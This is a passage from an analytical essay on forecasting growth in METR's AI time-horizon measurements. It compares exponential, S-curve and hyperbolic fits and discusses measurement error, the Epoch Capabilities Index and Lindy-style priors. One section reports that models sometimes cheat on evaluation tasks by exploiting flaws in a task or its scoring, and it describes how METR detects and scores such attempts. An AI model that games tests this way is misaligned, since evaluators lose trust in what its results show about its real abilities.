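The short window is the better guide to next year if the pace really changed in 2024. But it contains few models, and people chose its starting point after noticing the steep stretch. A line that starts where the points begin to climb shows a fast trend even if the climb is partly luck. The pace may also have changed again later, which even this window would blur. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) dates the start of the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic to October 2025, with a 95% interval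 of 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier pace on the company's own index.

In her January forecast for the end of 2026, Cotra gave a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Her 80th percentile is close to the extrapolation from the 2023 window and far below the 93 hours extrapolated from the 2024 window, so she treated the latter as quite unlikely.

### Testing the three lines against 2026

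METR measured several stronger models during the year. Here are its results next to what each line gives for the same date:

| | Claude Opus 4.6, February | Claude Mythos Preview, March | GPT-5.6 Sol, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line since 2019 | 7 hours | 8 hours | 11 hours |
| Line since 2023 | 8 hours | 10 hours | 16 hours |
| Line since 2024 | 9 hours | 14 hours | 28 hours |
| METR's measurement | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | at least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) | 11, 71 or over 270 hours |

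The estimate for Opus 4.6 is above all three lines, but all three are well inside its interval, so it can't be used to distinguish between them. People still took it as a sign of acceleration. In April, Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could yet say whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact, which was fair on the evidence he had.

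Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR tested in an early version, is somewhat better evidence. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by The Decoder, gives its interval as 8.5 to 55 hours. The slowest line, from the 2019 window, falls just below that interval. This is evidence against the 2019 window but doesn't rule it out, because the lines start from an uncertain 320 minutes.

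The way METR scores cheating can greatly change a model's estimated horizon, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Models sometimes cheat on these tests by exploiting a flaw in a task or its scoring to pass without doing the work. METR looks for such attempts with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious ones before settling the score. The estimated horizon is lower if METR counts cheating attempts as failures than if it counts them as successes. The choice makes little difference for most models, but METR's June estimate for Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on the rule. METR said these figures were not robust. The lowest matches the slowest trend line exactly, and the other two are far above the fastest. Going from 11 to 270 hours takes 4.6 doublings, or well over a year of progress at any of the recent rates.

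METR's update of 20 November 2026 is the best test so far because it has much longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months (110 days), which is between the figures for the 2023 and 2024 windows and far below the 196.5 days for the long window. At this pace the horizon would grow tenfold in a year, from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to about 54 hours.

So a bet in January that the 2019 trend would continue would have been too cautious, and a bet on the 2024 trend somewhat too bold. But the new doubling time isn't a clean test of the 19, 37 and 93 hour figures. Those figures are for the January suite, which has no task longer than 30 hours and so could never have confirmed 37 or 93. The update measures such lengths by adding new tasks, called TH2, which change the scale. According to Newsroom America, the human times for the longer tasks are estimates.

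METR's previous change of task suite shows how large such an effect can be. In January it increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, removing 15 and revising 53. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and those of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, though the models had not changed. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. Some of the shifts came from new software for running the tests, which raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 minutes to 164 and lowered o3's from 94 to 78 on identical tasks.

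A forecaster can avoid part of this problem by predicting how much the horizon will grow instead of its length in hours. If METR measures Opus 4.5 and a late-2026 model on the same new tasks, the forecaster can compare the ratio of their horizons with the 3.6-fold, 6.9-fold and 17-fold growth that the three windows imply. Any error that multiplies both horizons by the same factor cancels out of the ratio. If the old and new horizons come from different task suites, their errors may differ, so the error isn't guaranteed to cancel.

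### Errors in the individual horizons

The biggest source of error is the small number of long tasks. The January suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, twice as many as before, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Metavert reports that five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 to something like 8 or 20 hours.

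In METR's March analysis (2026), about 15% of the tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. Excluding them changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%, but it lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from a handful of machine learning tasks that involve making a program perform as well as possible. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation. Opus 4.6 seems unusually good at this kind of work. Even so, the lower figure is almost exactly what the slowest of the three lines gives for February.

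The fitted curve adds an error of its own. METR's formula implies that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, but strong models occasionally do. These failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR refit the curve as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this change could only improve its results.

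METR corrected a related mistake on 3 March 2026. Its fitting procedure had penalized steep slopes (a technique called regularization), which made every curve slightly too shallow. The penalty raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones, making the trend a little too steep. Removing it cut recent horizons by up to 20%, though Opus 4.5's fell by less, from 320 minutes to 293. Using 293 in the calculation from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would lengthen the doubling time from 113 days to about 119, if Sonnet's horizon stayed the same. The January doubling times are therefore probably a bit too short, but not by enough to explain the difference between the windows.

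METR also tried other curves, which changed the estimated 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5. It compared the curves by fitting each one with one family of similar tasks left out, then checking how well the curve predicted the results on that family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information.

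The human task times are also uncertain. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to rank that high partly because someone overestimated them, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. When METR capped every task at eight hours, recent horizons fell by 10 to 15%.

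METR then tried SIMEX, a technique that adds extra noise to the task lengths, tracks how the estimates change, and extrapolates back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, the resulting horizon was 7 hours 38 minutes, or 36% lower. METR warns against relying on the exact number, since the same amount of added noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found an error in the other direction. METR's task lengths leave out people who tried and failed, and taking those failures into account raises horizons by 28 to 47%. The reanalysis also found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

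These findings are more compatible than they might seem. Suppose METR's SIMEX result is right and the horizon of Opus 4.6 should be 36% lower, with earlier models unaffected. The doubling time measured from GPT-4 then rises by 9%, from 138 days to 151, while the doubling time measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet rises by 22%, from 97 days to 118. The trend over several years is robust to errors of this size, but estimates of the recent pace are much less so.

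METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested. ErnestScribbler, who points this out, has asked METR for the data. If so, the recorded times for hard tasks are shorter than average people would have taken, and the true growth in horizons is faster than METR's estimate. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin makes a related but broader objection that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. This is a good reason to distrust a statement such as "this model can do 16-hour tasks", but a weaker reason to distrust the doubling time.

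### The ECI since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a second way to measure the pace of progress, and it doesn't depend on how long tasks take humans. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024, by about 15 points a year instead of roughly 8. A later estimate, using data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024.

The scores of individual models are consistent with this. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Scores rose by an average of 14 points a year from o1 to Astra, with a rate of 11.5 before GPT-5 and 16 after it. The difference between those two rates is weak evidence of acceleration, because an error of a point or two in GPT-5's score would account for a good part of it.

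Ho and colleagues fitted a formula relating capability scores to time horizons, which we can use to compare the two measures. Judging by the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on each scale, one ECI point equals about 0.043 of their units. A rise of 8 ECI points a year then means the time horizon doubles about every 200 days, and a rise of 14 to 16 points means it doubles every 99 to 113 days. These doubling times are very close to METR's long-run figure of 196.5 days and its November figure of about 110 days.

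The agreement is encouraging but weaker evidence than it looks, because Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to METR's horizons, and the two measures may share the distortion that Lewis suspects. Epoch AI has also looked for a break in the trend on separate metrics. It found acceleration on three of them, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train on them. It found none on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine learning problems that models attempt without outside tools. That isn't strong evidence against a general speed-up, because there was only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Still, the acceleration may not extend to work that is hard to check.

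The ECI is most useful for judging whether a surprising result departs from the trend. When METR published its figure for Mythos Preview in May, many people took it as a leap. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models, pointed to a graph by Naam that showed the model close to the ECI's trend. Later data support him, as the ECI has kept rising by 14 to 16 points a year. The most natural reading of both measures is that the pace sped up once, around 2024, and has been fairly steady since. A forecaster who believes this should give the most weight to data since 2024, without assuming that the trend will keep getting steeper.

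### Reporting a range

A single line on a chart doesn't show how uncertain we are about the horizon's growth rate or, separately, about our measurements of the horizon. These two uncertainties are easiest to combine when expressed in doublings, because multiplicative errors in the horizon then become additive.

Take a forecast of growth over one year. A forecaster who accepts the November figure of 110 days expects 3.3 doublings. The 2019 window gives 1.9 and the 2024 window gives 4.1, so a reasonable judgment is 3.3 doublings, with four chances in five of being within 1.1 of that. METR says the choice of tasks often puts a horizon off by a factor of two in either direction, which is one doubling at the 95% level and about 0.65 at the 80% level. This error applies to the model at the start and to the model at the end. If the three errors are independent, their sizes combine as

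$$\sqrt{1.1^2 + 0.65^2 + 0.65^2} \approx 1.4 \text{ doublings}$$

The forecast is then tenfold growth, with an 80% range from about 4-fold to about 27-fold. The range is wide, but it excludes a year in which the horizon only doubles. It may be slightly too wide, because the two models face the same tasks and some of the errors will cancel. It doesn't cover a change in the rules on cheating, which alone could have moved Sol's result by more than the whole range. Those rules therefore have to be the same for both models.

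Over two years, the central forecast is hundredfold growth, with an 80% range of about 19-fold to 520-fold. Nearly all of the extra width comes from uncertainty about the doubling time, because an error there compounds every month while the measurement errors stay the same size. Better tests would therefore improve a one-year forecast much more than a three-year one.

A forecaster should publish the range along with the choices behind it: the task suite, the success rate, the models at each end, and the doubling time for every window tried. Cotra's January forecast gave percentiles, which is good practice, but her 80th percentile was only 2.7 times her 20th. The calculation above gives a ratio of about 3.7 for the same percentiles. Both ranges assume that the line stays straight, so a forecaster has to add any chance of a plateau separately.

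## Telling an exponential from an S-curve

Fitting an S-curve to METR's time horizons and seeing where it levels off is a poor way to estimate the chance of a plateau, because an S-curve far below its ceiling is almost exactly an exponential.

### Why early data fit both curves

Suppose the time horizon follows the logistic curve $h(t) = L/(1+e^{-k(t-t_0)})$, with ceiling $L$, initial growth rate $k$ and inflection date $t_0$. Long before $t_0$, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1. Dropping the 1 leaves

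$$h(t) \approx L\,e^{-kt_0}\cdot e^{kt}$$

This is an exponential whose starting value is $L\,e^{-kt_0}$. The ceiling and the inflection date affect it only through that product, so early data can't determine either one. If you raise the ceiling tenfold and move the inflection 3.3 doubling times later, the early curve stays the same. At METR's latest doubling time of about 110 days, that delay is about a year, so the same early data fit a ceiling of 100 hours with an inflection next year or a ceiling of 1,000 hours with an inflection the year after.

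Because the growth rate is $k(1-h/L)$, a horizon that starts out doubling every 110 days slows down like this:

| Share of the ceiling reached | Doubling time at that moment | Time left until the inflection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 111 days | 2 years |
| 10% | 122 days | 11 months |
| 25% | 147 days | 6 months |
| 50% | 220 days | none |

When a logistic curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by only 10%. That slowdown would be hard to detect in METR's data, where the doubling time ranges from 89 to 197 days depending on the window. The curve is also only 10% below the exponential it started on, because the growth rate and the exponential are both multiplied by $1-h/L$, where $h$ is the current horizon and $L$ is the ceiling. The curve doesn't fall to half the exponential until the inflection point, and even that gap could be missed, because METR's horizon estimates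 are commonly off by a factor of two.

This matters for a bet of one to three years, because one year of results could easily fail to show an S-curve that would be clear after two. Suppose the horizon is now at a tenth of its ceiling. It would grow 5.3-fold in the next year, passing the inflection point, and only 1.7-fold in the year after. A forecaster who expects the exponential to continue, at about tenfold a year, has an 80% range of roughly 4-fold to 27-fold for the first year, so the first year's growth would fall inside that range. The two-year total would be about 9-fold, well below the forecaster's range of 19-fold to 520-fold.

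### The dampening may not show at all

As Armstrong points out in *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, a logistic curve has three unknowns, so three exact measurements determine it. But small errors in those measurements can greatly change the implied ceiling. For example, horizons of 1, 1.98 and 3.88 hours at equal intervals imply a ceiling of 100 hours. If the last measurement were 2% lower, the implied ceiling would be 33 hours, and if it were 1% higher, there would be no ceiling at all. Independent errors average out, so enough data would eventually overcome noise if it were the only difficulty.

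Armstrong's main argument is that real processes needn't follow a logistic curve. One can write a more general S-curve as

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = k\,h\,\big[1-g(h/L)\big]$$

where $g$ is a dampening function, close to 0 when $h$ is small and equal to 1 at the ceiling. The logistic curve is the special case $g(x)=x$. It suits an epidemic in which everyone meets friends at random: once half the population has the disease, half of the people a patient meets have it already, so growth is half as fast. Real people have unequal numbers of friends, who know each other and change their behaviour during an epidemic, so the real $g$ is different.

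With $g(x)=x^2$, growth would have slowed by only 1% at a tenth of the ceiling. Armstrong also considers a curve with no dampening at first and strong dampening later. Until the dampening starts, no measurement, however precise, can distinguish this curve from a true exponential. He gives the example of a new technology whose first users are enthusiasts. If later customers behave differently, sales to enthusiasts can't be used to predict where sales will level off.

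Sometimes the ceiling is known independently of the data, as with a disease, which can't infect more people than there are. In such cases, Armstrong suggests drawing the exponential up to the ceiling and then estimating how far the real curve will lag behind it. Nobody knows the ceiling for the time horizon. A forecaster who expects a plateau has to argue for a particular cause, such as a shortage of money or power, because the shape of the curve so far provides almost no evidence about whether growth will level off.

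### The S-curve fitted to METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, the preprint that the Foundation for American Innovation used as its example of "exponential blindness". They took the 15 models that METR classed as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and looked for the logistic curve with the smallest mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the curve and the measured horizons.

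The best-fitting S-curve had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint came out. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Assuming the horizons are in minutes, the S-curve typically missed by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18. Kwa and colleagues had also fitted an S-curve to METR's data, but its inflection point was far in the future.

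The disagreement most likely comes from how error is measured. Squared error in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest models. On this task suite, a curve that put GPT-4's horizon at zero instead of about five minutes would add less than 2 to the mean squared error, while a curve that missed GPT-5's 137 minutes by a quarter would add 78. METR fits its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, where an error by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues therefore compared an S-curve fitted to minimise squared error in minutes with an exponential fitted to logarithms, and scored both by squared error in minutes, which favours the S-curve. The S-curve also has three adjustable parameters to the exponential's two, which gives it a further advantage.

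Fitting the logarithm of the horizon is better here because METR's errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. A factor-of-two error is a few minutes for GPT-4 and more than an hour for GPT-5. The curve's typical miss of five minutes is far smaller than the uncertainty in the newest horizons, so the close fit is weak evidence that the curve is right.

Ge and colleagues concede much of this. They call the comparison unfair because the two methods minimise different errors, and they note that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They claim only to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. The version for ICML, a machine learning conference, has the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026). Its abstract keeps the disclaimer and adds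 a call for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts. The call is sensible, but the analysis can't support so strong a title.

### What the next models scored

The preprint doesn't give the curve's ceiling, but one can estimate it, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures from that summer. OpenAI's o3, released seven weeks before the fitted inflection, had a horizon of 92 minutes, and Grok 4, released five weeks after it, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Half the ceiling should be between the two, so the ceiling is about 3.1 to 3.7 hours.

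Claude Opus 4.5 appeared five days after the last model in the preprint's data. METR estimated its time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on the original task suite, according to *How to game the METR plot*. That is above the ceiling, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, so this model alone is weak evidence against the ceiling. Gulyas (2026), in *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that success rates fall along a logistic curve as tasks get longer. The refit gave about 3.7 hours for Opus 4.5, right at the ceiling, and about 6.2 hours for GPT-5.2, which followed in December.

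METR then enlarged its suite, which raised o3's horizon by about 30% and GPT-5's by 55%. The ceiling must be raised to match, to between 4 and 6 hours. The lower end of Claude Opus 4.6's interval still falls within that range, but Claude Mythos Preview's interval starts at 8.5 hours.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report by The Information, says the November update estimates that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take humans about a working week. That is roughly seven to ten times the S-curve's ceiling. The new tasks make this a rough figure, but METR's estimate would have to be at least seven times too high for the S-curve to hold.

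So the fitted S-curve failed within months. An S-curve with a higher ceiling will always be possible, because anyone can refit the curve after each new model and find another inflection point nearby. Energy forecasters similarly kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off. A refitted curve should be judged only on how well it predicts models released after the refit.

### A stack of S-curves

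Ge and colleagues also make a better argument, which doesn't depend on that curve. They suggest that the smooth trend combines two technologies, the base model and the training in reasoning that developers add to it. Since reasoning needs a good base model and makes it much more useful, they multiply the two:

$$h(t) = \gamma_1\, b(t)\,\big[1+\gamma_2\, r(t)\big]$$

Here $b$ and $r$ are logistic curves for base ability and reasoning, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set how much each contributes, and the reasoning term counts only for models trained to reason. In the fit, the base curve's inflection point is 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve's is 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then levels off.

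Ge and colleagues also tried exponentials in place of the two logistic curves, and the mean squared error rose from 204 to 2,875. This increase can't establish which shape is better, because they fitted the versions to the models' successes and failures on individual tasks but compared them in squared minutes. With $\gamma_2$ at zero, the exponential version is just METR's plain exponential, which has an error of 340, so a search for the smallest error could have reached 340 or lower.

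Their theorem is more informative. It describes the product of $n$ logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection, the product grows exponentially at $n$ times the rate of a single curve. At each inflection, the growth rate drops by about the rate of one curve, and after the last, the product levels off. Suppose three techniques would each double the horizon every 12 months on its own. Together they double it every four months. When the first runs out, the doubling time rises to six months, and when the second runs out, to 12. Growth stops after the third runs out.

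A fixed set of techniques therefore produces a line that keeps getting flatter on a logarithmic chart. The line stays straight only if new techniques replace the exhausted ones. If each eventually yields a tenfold gain, one has to arrive about every 13 months to keep the doubling time near four months. This is the strongest point in the preprint. Extending METR's line assumes that breakthroughs will keep arriving, which the line itself gives no reason to expect.

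Still, the trend has already lasted through several changes of technique, which gives some evidence of how often such changes occur. A bet that it will continue for another one to three years depends on only a few more of them. Ge and colleagues leave it to people who know the field to judge whether to expect another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

In November 2026, OpenAI published evidence on the base curve in the form of its base models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict unseen text. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress over that time must have come mostly from reasoning and other training after the base model was finished, which fits Ge and colleagues' account well.

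But perplexity began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and Zvi describes the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 as a huge leap. A technique that seemed to have reached its limit produced further gains, which doesn't fit a single logistic curve with a fixed ceiling. The data come from one company, and a change in how its models split text into tokens may have distorted them. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts this but considers it possible.

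The reasoning curve has had a partial test too. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January update, noted that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It expected growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending on computation and developers could no longer scale it up so fast. Reinforcement learning now takes up most of the computation, but METR's November update still implies tenfold growth a year. The slowdown could still appear within the post's forecast, which runs to the end of 2027.

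Ge and colleagues' combined curve has held up longer than their first one. METR's old trend line, which doubles every seven months, reaches roughly 6 or 7 hours in early July 2026. At that point the reasoning curve is at about half its ceiling, so the combined curve should level off at no more than about 14 hours, or some 20 hours on the enlarged suite. The result for Mythos Preview is compatible with that. Astra's result of a working week is not, but it is a single figure from a new set of tasks, so the evidence against the combined curve is much weaker than the evidence against the first.

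### Fits that curve upward

Some forecasters expect the trend to bend the other way. If better models speed up the research that produces their successors, the growth rate rises along with the horizon, and the line gets steeper even on a logarithmic chart. A common formula for this is the hyperbola

$$h(t) = \frac{A}{(t_1-t)^q}$$

where $A$ sets the scale and $q$ sets how abruptly the curve rises. It goes to infinity at the date $t_1$, which people call a singularity. No real horizon can become infinite, so $t_1$ is really a date by which the formula must have stopped working.

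The growth rate of this curve is $q/(t_1-t)$, so measuring today's growth rate gives the ratio but not $q$ or $t_1$ separately. At a doubling time of 110 days, the singularity is five months away if $q=1$, ten months away if $q=2$ and 26 months away if $q=5$. As $q$ increases further, the date moves later without limit and the hyperbola approaches an ordinary exponential. The date of a singularity is as hard to estimate as the ceiling of an S-curve, because both require detecting a small change in the growth rate, and the usual errors are large enough to hide such a change or make one appear where there is none.

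An exponential fits METR's 2025 data better than a hyperbola when both curves minimise the same error. Kwa and colleagues also found that the exponential fitted substantially better. Hyperbolas have benefited from the same unfair comparison as the S-curve, in which a curve fitted to raw horizons can look much better than an exponential fitted to their logarithms.

Moss, in the updated version of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, compared shapes more fairly by fitting them all the same way, directly to the models' successes and failures. He tried four curves for ability over time: a straight line (which makes horizons exponential), two that can bend upward, and one with a ceiling. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. The straight line reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, the quadratic curve reaches it in November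 2027, and the curve with a ceiling almost never does. When he tried a curve with a singularity, the data barely moved his estimate of its date from his starting assumptions.

A METR employee replied that the curves' fits might differ more with data going back to GPT-2. Moss refitted them with all the available models and found the scores still close, though the older models added a visible kink that no smooth curve fit well. In a comment, Korenblit reported fitting two straight lines with a break in early 2024. The broken line got 64% of the weight in a comparison with a single line, "a lean, not a clear win". A single break would be consistent with the arrival of a new technique such as reasoning, and it gives no reason to expect further acceleration.

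Forecasts of runaway growth have failed too. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, included a curve that grew faster than an exponential. A commenter on tdo's post noted that the curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes that August. Even in September 2026, 80,000 Hours put the figure at about three hours.

METR's study of Anthropic is better evidence for an upward bend, since it found that progress there had roughly doubled in speed. But the size of the bend depends on the choice of data. According to Infobae, METR warns that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Zvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace. The steeper slope appears only when METR includes models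 that Anthropic hasn't released. A forecaster can reasonably give some weight to acceleration, but shouldn't rely on a date obtained by fitting a hyperbola.

### What real slowing would look like

The most direct test is to plot the percentage growth rate against the horizon instead of the date. An exponential gives a flat line, while a logistic curve gives a line that slopes down and reaches zero at the ceiling. So far METR's data slope upward, since the latest doubling time is much shorter than the long-run one. A plateau would have to begin with doubling times getting longer.

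A slowdown would take most of a year to detect. If the doubling time lengthened from 110 to 220 days, as it does at the inflection of the curve above, the horizon would be 0.8 doublings short of the old trend after six months. If each measured horizon can be off by a factor of two, the ratio between two of them can be off by about 1.4 doublings at the 95% level. The shortfall would reach that size after about ten months, or slightly sooner if growth kept slowing. One disappointing model or a quarter with little progress is therefore poor evidence of a plateau. A full year in which the horizon only doubled would be strong evidence against the current pace.

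The comparison also needs unchanged tasks that the newer model can still fail, because a saturated suite looks like a plateau in capability on a chart. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the full title of their update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

A bend in the curve can also come from the scale. Nguyen and Fithian found an uneven link between how long tasks take humans and how difficult they are for AI, and this unevenness may continue among longer tasks. A real slowdown should therefore also appear on other measures. The ECI has shown none so far. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown by 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version has grown by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

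Public measurements could also flatten because companies don't release their best models. Anthropic's unreleased models already change the shape of its trend, and a longer gap between training and release would look like a plateau from outside. The most convincing case for a real plateau would combine a year of slow growth on unchanged tasks, a falling ECI growth rate, and evidence from inside the companies that progress in their unreleased models had slowed too.

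## How long trends last when their causes are not understood

A forecaster who can't tell from the curve where growth will level off still needs to estimate the probability that it will continue. The blogger Scott Alexander proposed a default in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. He thinks the best method is to understand the process behind a trend, as epidemiologists do when they work out how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it. AI forecasters understand some parts of the process behind AI progress, such as what data centres cost, but nobody really knows why adding computation keeps producing better models, or whether it might stop doing so.

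Someone who treats the whole field as a black box should therefore use Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will probably last about as long as it already has. Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so he expects the trend to last about seven more years and gives a 22% chance that it ends within two years. He thinks that people who predict a plateau should either offer a model of its cause or explain why they reject this default.

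### Gott's formula

Lindy's was a New York delicatessen where, according to a 1964 anecdote, people discussed how long comedians' careers would last. The formula behind Alexander's 22% comes from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), which assumes you aren't observing a thing at a special moment in its existence.

Let $t$ be the trend's age and $T$ its unknown total lifespan. If the moment isn't special, the fraction of its life already over, $t/T$, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least $x$ more years if $T \geq t+x$, which is the same as $t/T \leq t/(t+x)$. A number equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 is below $t/(t+x)$ with exactly that probability, so

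$$P(\text{at least } x \text{ more years}) = \frac{t}{t+x}$$

A seven-year trend has an 88% chance of lasting one more year, a 78% chance of lasting two and a 70% chance of lasting three. Alexander illustrates this with geysers. If all you know about a geyser is that it last erupted ten minutes ago, the formula gives an 86% chance of an eruption in the next hour, compared with about one in 900 million if it last erupted 100,000 years ago.

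Setting $x = t$ gives a probability of one half, so the median remaining life is seven years. Alexander writes that a process continues for about as long again "on average", but this distribution has an infinite mean, because $t/(t+x)$ falls so slowly that the small chances of very long lifespans add up without limit. Ord (2023) points out in *The Lindy Effect* that the median and the mean remaining life can't both always equal the current age. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, whose 1982 book was the first to pose the rule clearly, stated it for the mean. In his version, the chance of lasting $x$ more years is the square of Gott's figure, so a seven-year trend has a 77% chance of lasting one more year, a 60% chance of lasting two and a 49% chance of lasting three. If we took "on average" literally, the chance that the trend ends within two years would be 40% instead of 22%.

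Ord also derives the median version without assuming an observer at a random moment. Suppose the trend has a constant yearly risk $k$ of ending, which we don't know, and every value from 0 up to some maximum $K$ is equally likely. For a given $k$, the chance of reaching age $t$ is $e^{-kt}$. Averaging over the possible values gives

$$S(t) = \frac{1-e^{-Kt}}{Kt} \approx \frac{1}{Kt}$$

once $Kt$ is large. The chance that a trend of age $t$ survives another $x$ years is $S(t+x)/S(t)$, which is again about $t/(t+x)$. In this derivation the trend never becomes any sturdier. Each year it survives is simply evidence that its risk was low all along.

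### When the trend began

The answer depends heavily on the starting date:

| Trend dated from | Age in late 2026 | 1 more year | 2 more years | 3 more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, Alexander's date for GPT-1 | 9 years | 90% | 82% | 75% |
| 2019, his start of the current era | 7 years | 88% | 78% | 70% |
| April 2024, Epoch AI's date for faster growth | 2.6 years | 72% | 57% | 46% |
| October 2025, METR's date for the speed-up at Anthropic | 1.1 years | 52% | 35% | 27% |

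Alexander admits that counting from 2019 is somewhat arbitrary. It also conflicts with his own rule, which is to count from the last time the trend changed shape. On the most natural reading of METR's and Epoch AI's data, that change came around 2024. The faster trend was therefore only about 2.1 years old when he wrote, which under his rule implies roughly an even chance of it ending within two years.

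The 2019 row is about whether AI will keep improving exponentially at a broadly similar pace, while the 2024 row is about whether it will keep improving at the present pace. If the present pace ended, growth might fall back to a doubling every seven months or speed up again. The formula doesn't predict which, so the chance that growth will match *or beat* the present pace for three years should be somewhat higher than 46%.

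### Solar power, birth rates, airspeed and Moore's law

Alexander supports the default with a list of S-curves that forecasters drew too early, including the one fitted to METR's data. The International Energy Agency's yearly World Energy Outlook (which Alexander credits to a "World Energy Organization") repeatedly forecast that new solar installations would level off, but they kept growing. United Nations demographers also kept projecting that declines in countries' birth rates were about to ease. Alexander thinks South Korea's decline may finally have flattened last year, while those of Colombia and Chile continue.

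Solar power also shows the risk of extrapolating too far. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) compared one of the Agency's most favourable scenarios, in which solar panels supply 16% of the world's electricity in 2050, with a simple extrapolation in which solar supplies 20% of all energy by 2027. Solar supplied only about 7% of electricity in 2024, and a much smaller share of all energy, so the extrapolation will miss by a wide margin. Farmer and Lafond had cautioned that production seems more likely than cost to deviate from an exponential trend.

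Airspeed records rose through three or four generations of engine, from propellers to turbojets to ramjets, and then reached a plateau. Each generation improved until it neared its limits and a better one replaced it. The last reached about 3,500 km/h, and nobody was willing to pay for a successor. Official records began in 1906, and the current one was set in 1976. Gott's formula, applied that year, would have given progress a 96% chance of lasting three more years. One such miss can't refute the formula, since every long trend ends when the formula still gives it good odds. But the plateau weakens the argument that AI's past changes of technique make further ones likely, because airspeed records stopped rising after a longer run of such changes.

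Moore's law, which Alexander doesn't discuss, is the best-known trend to have outlived expectations. Gordon Moore described it in 1965, and it is usually stated as a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Farmer and Lafond have 38 years of data on the cost of a transistor, which fell by an average of 39% a year. In the tenth year, Gott's formula would have given the decline only a 26% chance of lasting all 38. The trend has since slowed but not stopped. Because computers improved faster than exponentially over longer spans, Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less.

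### How well technology trends extrapolate

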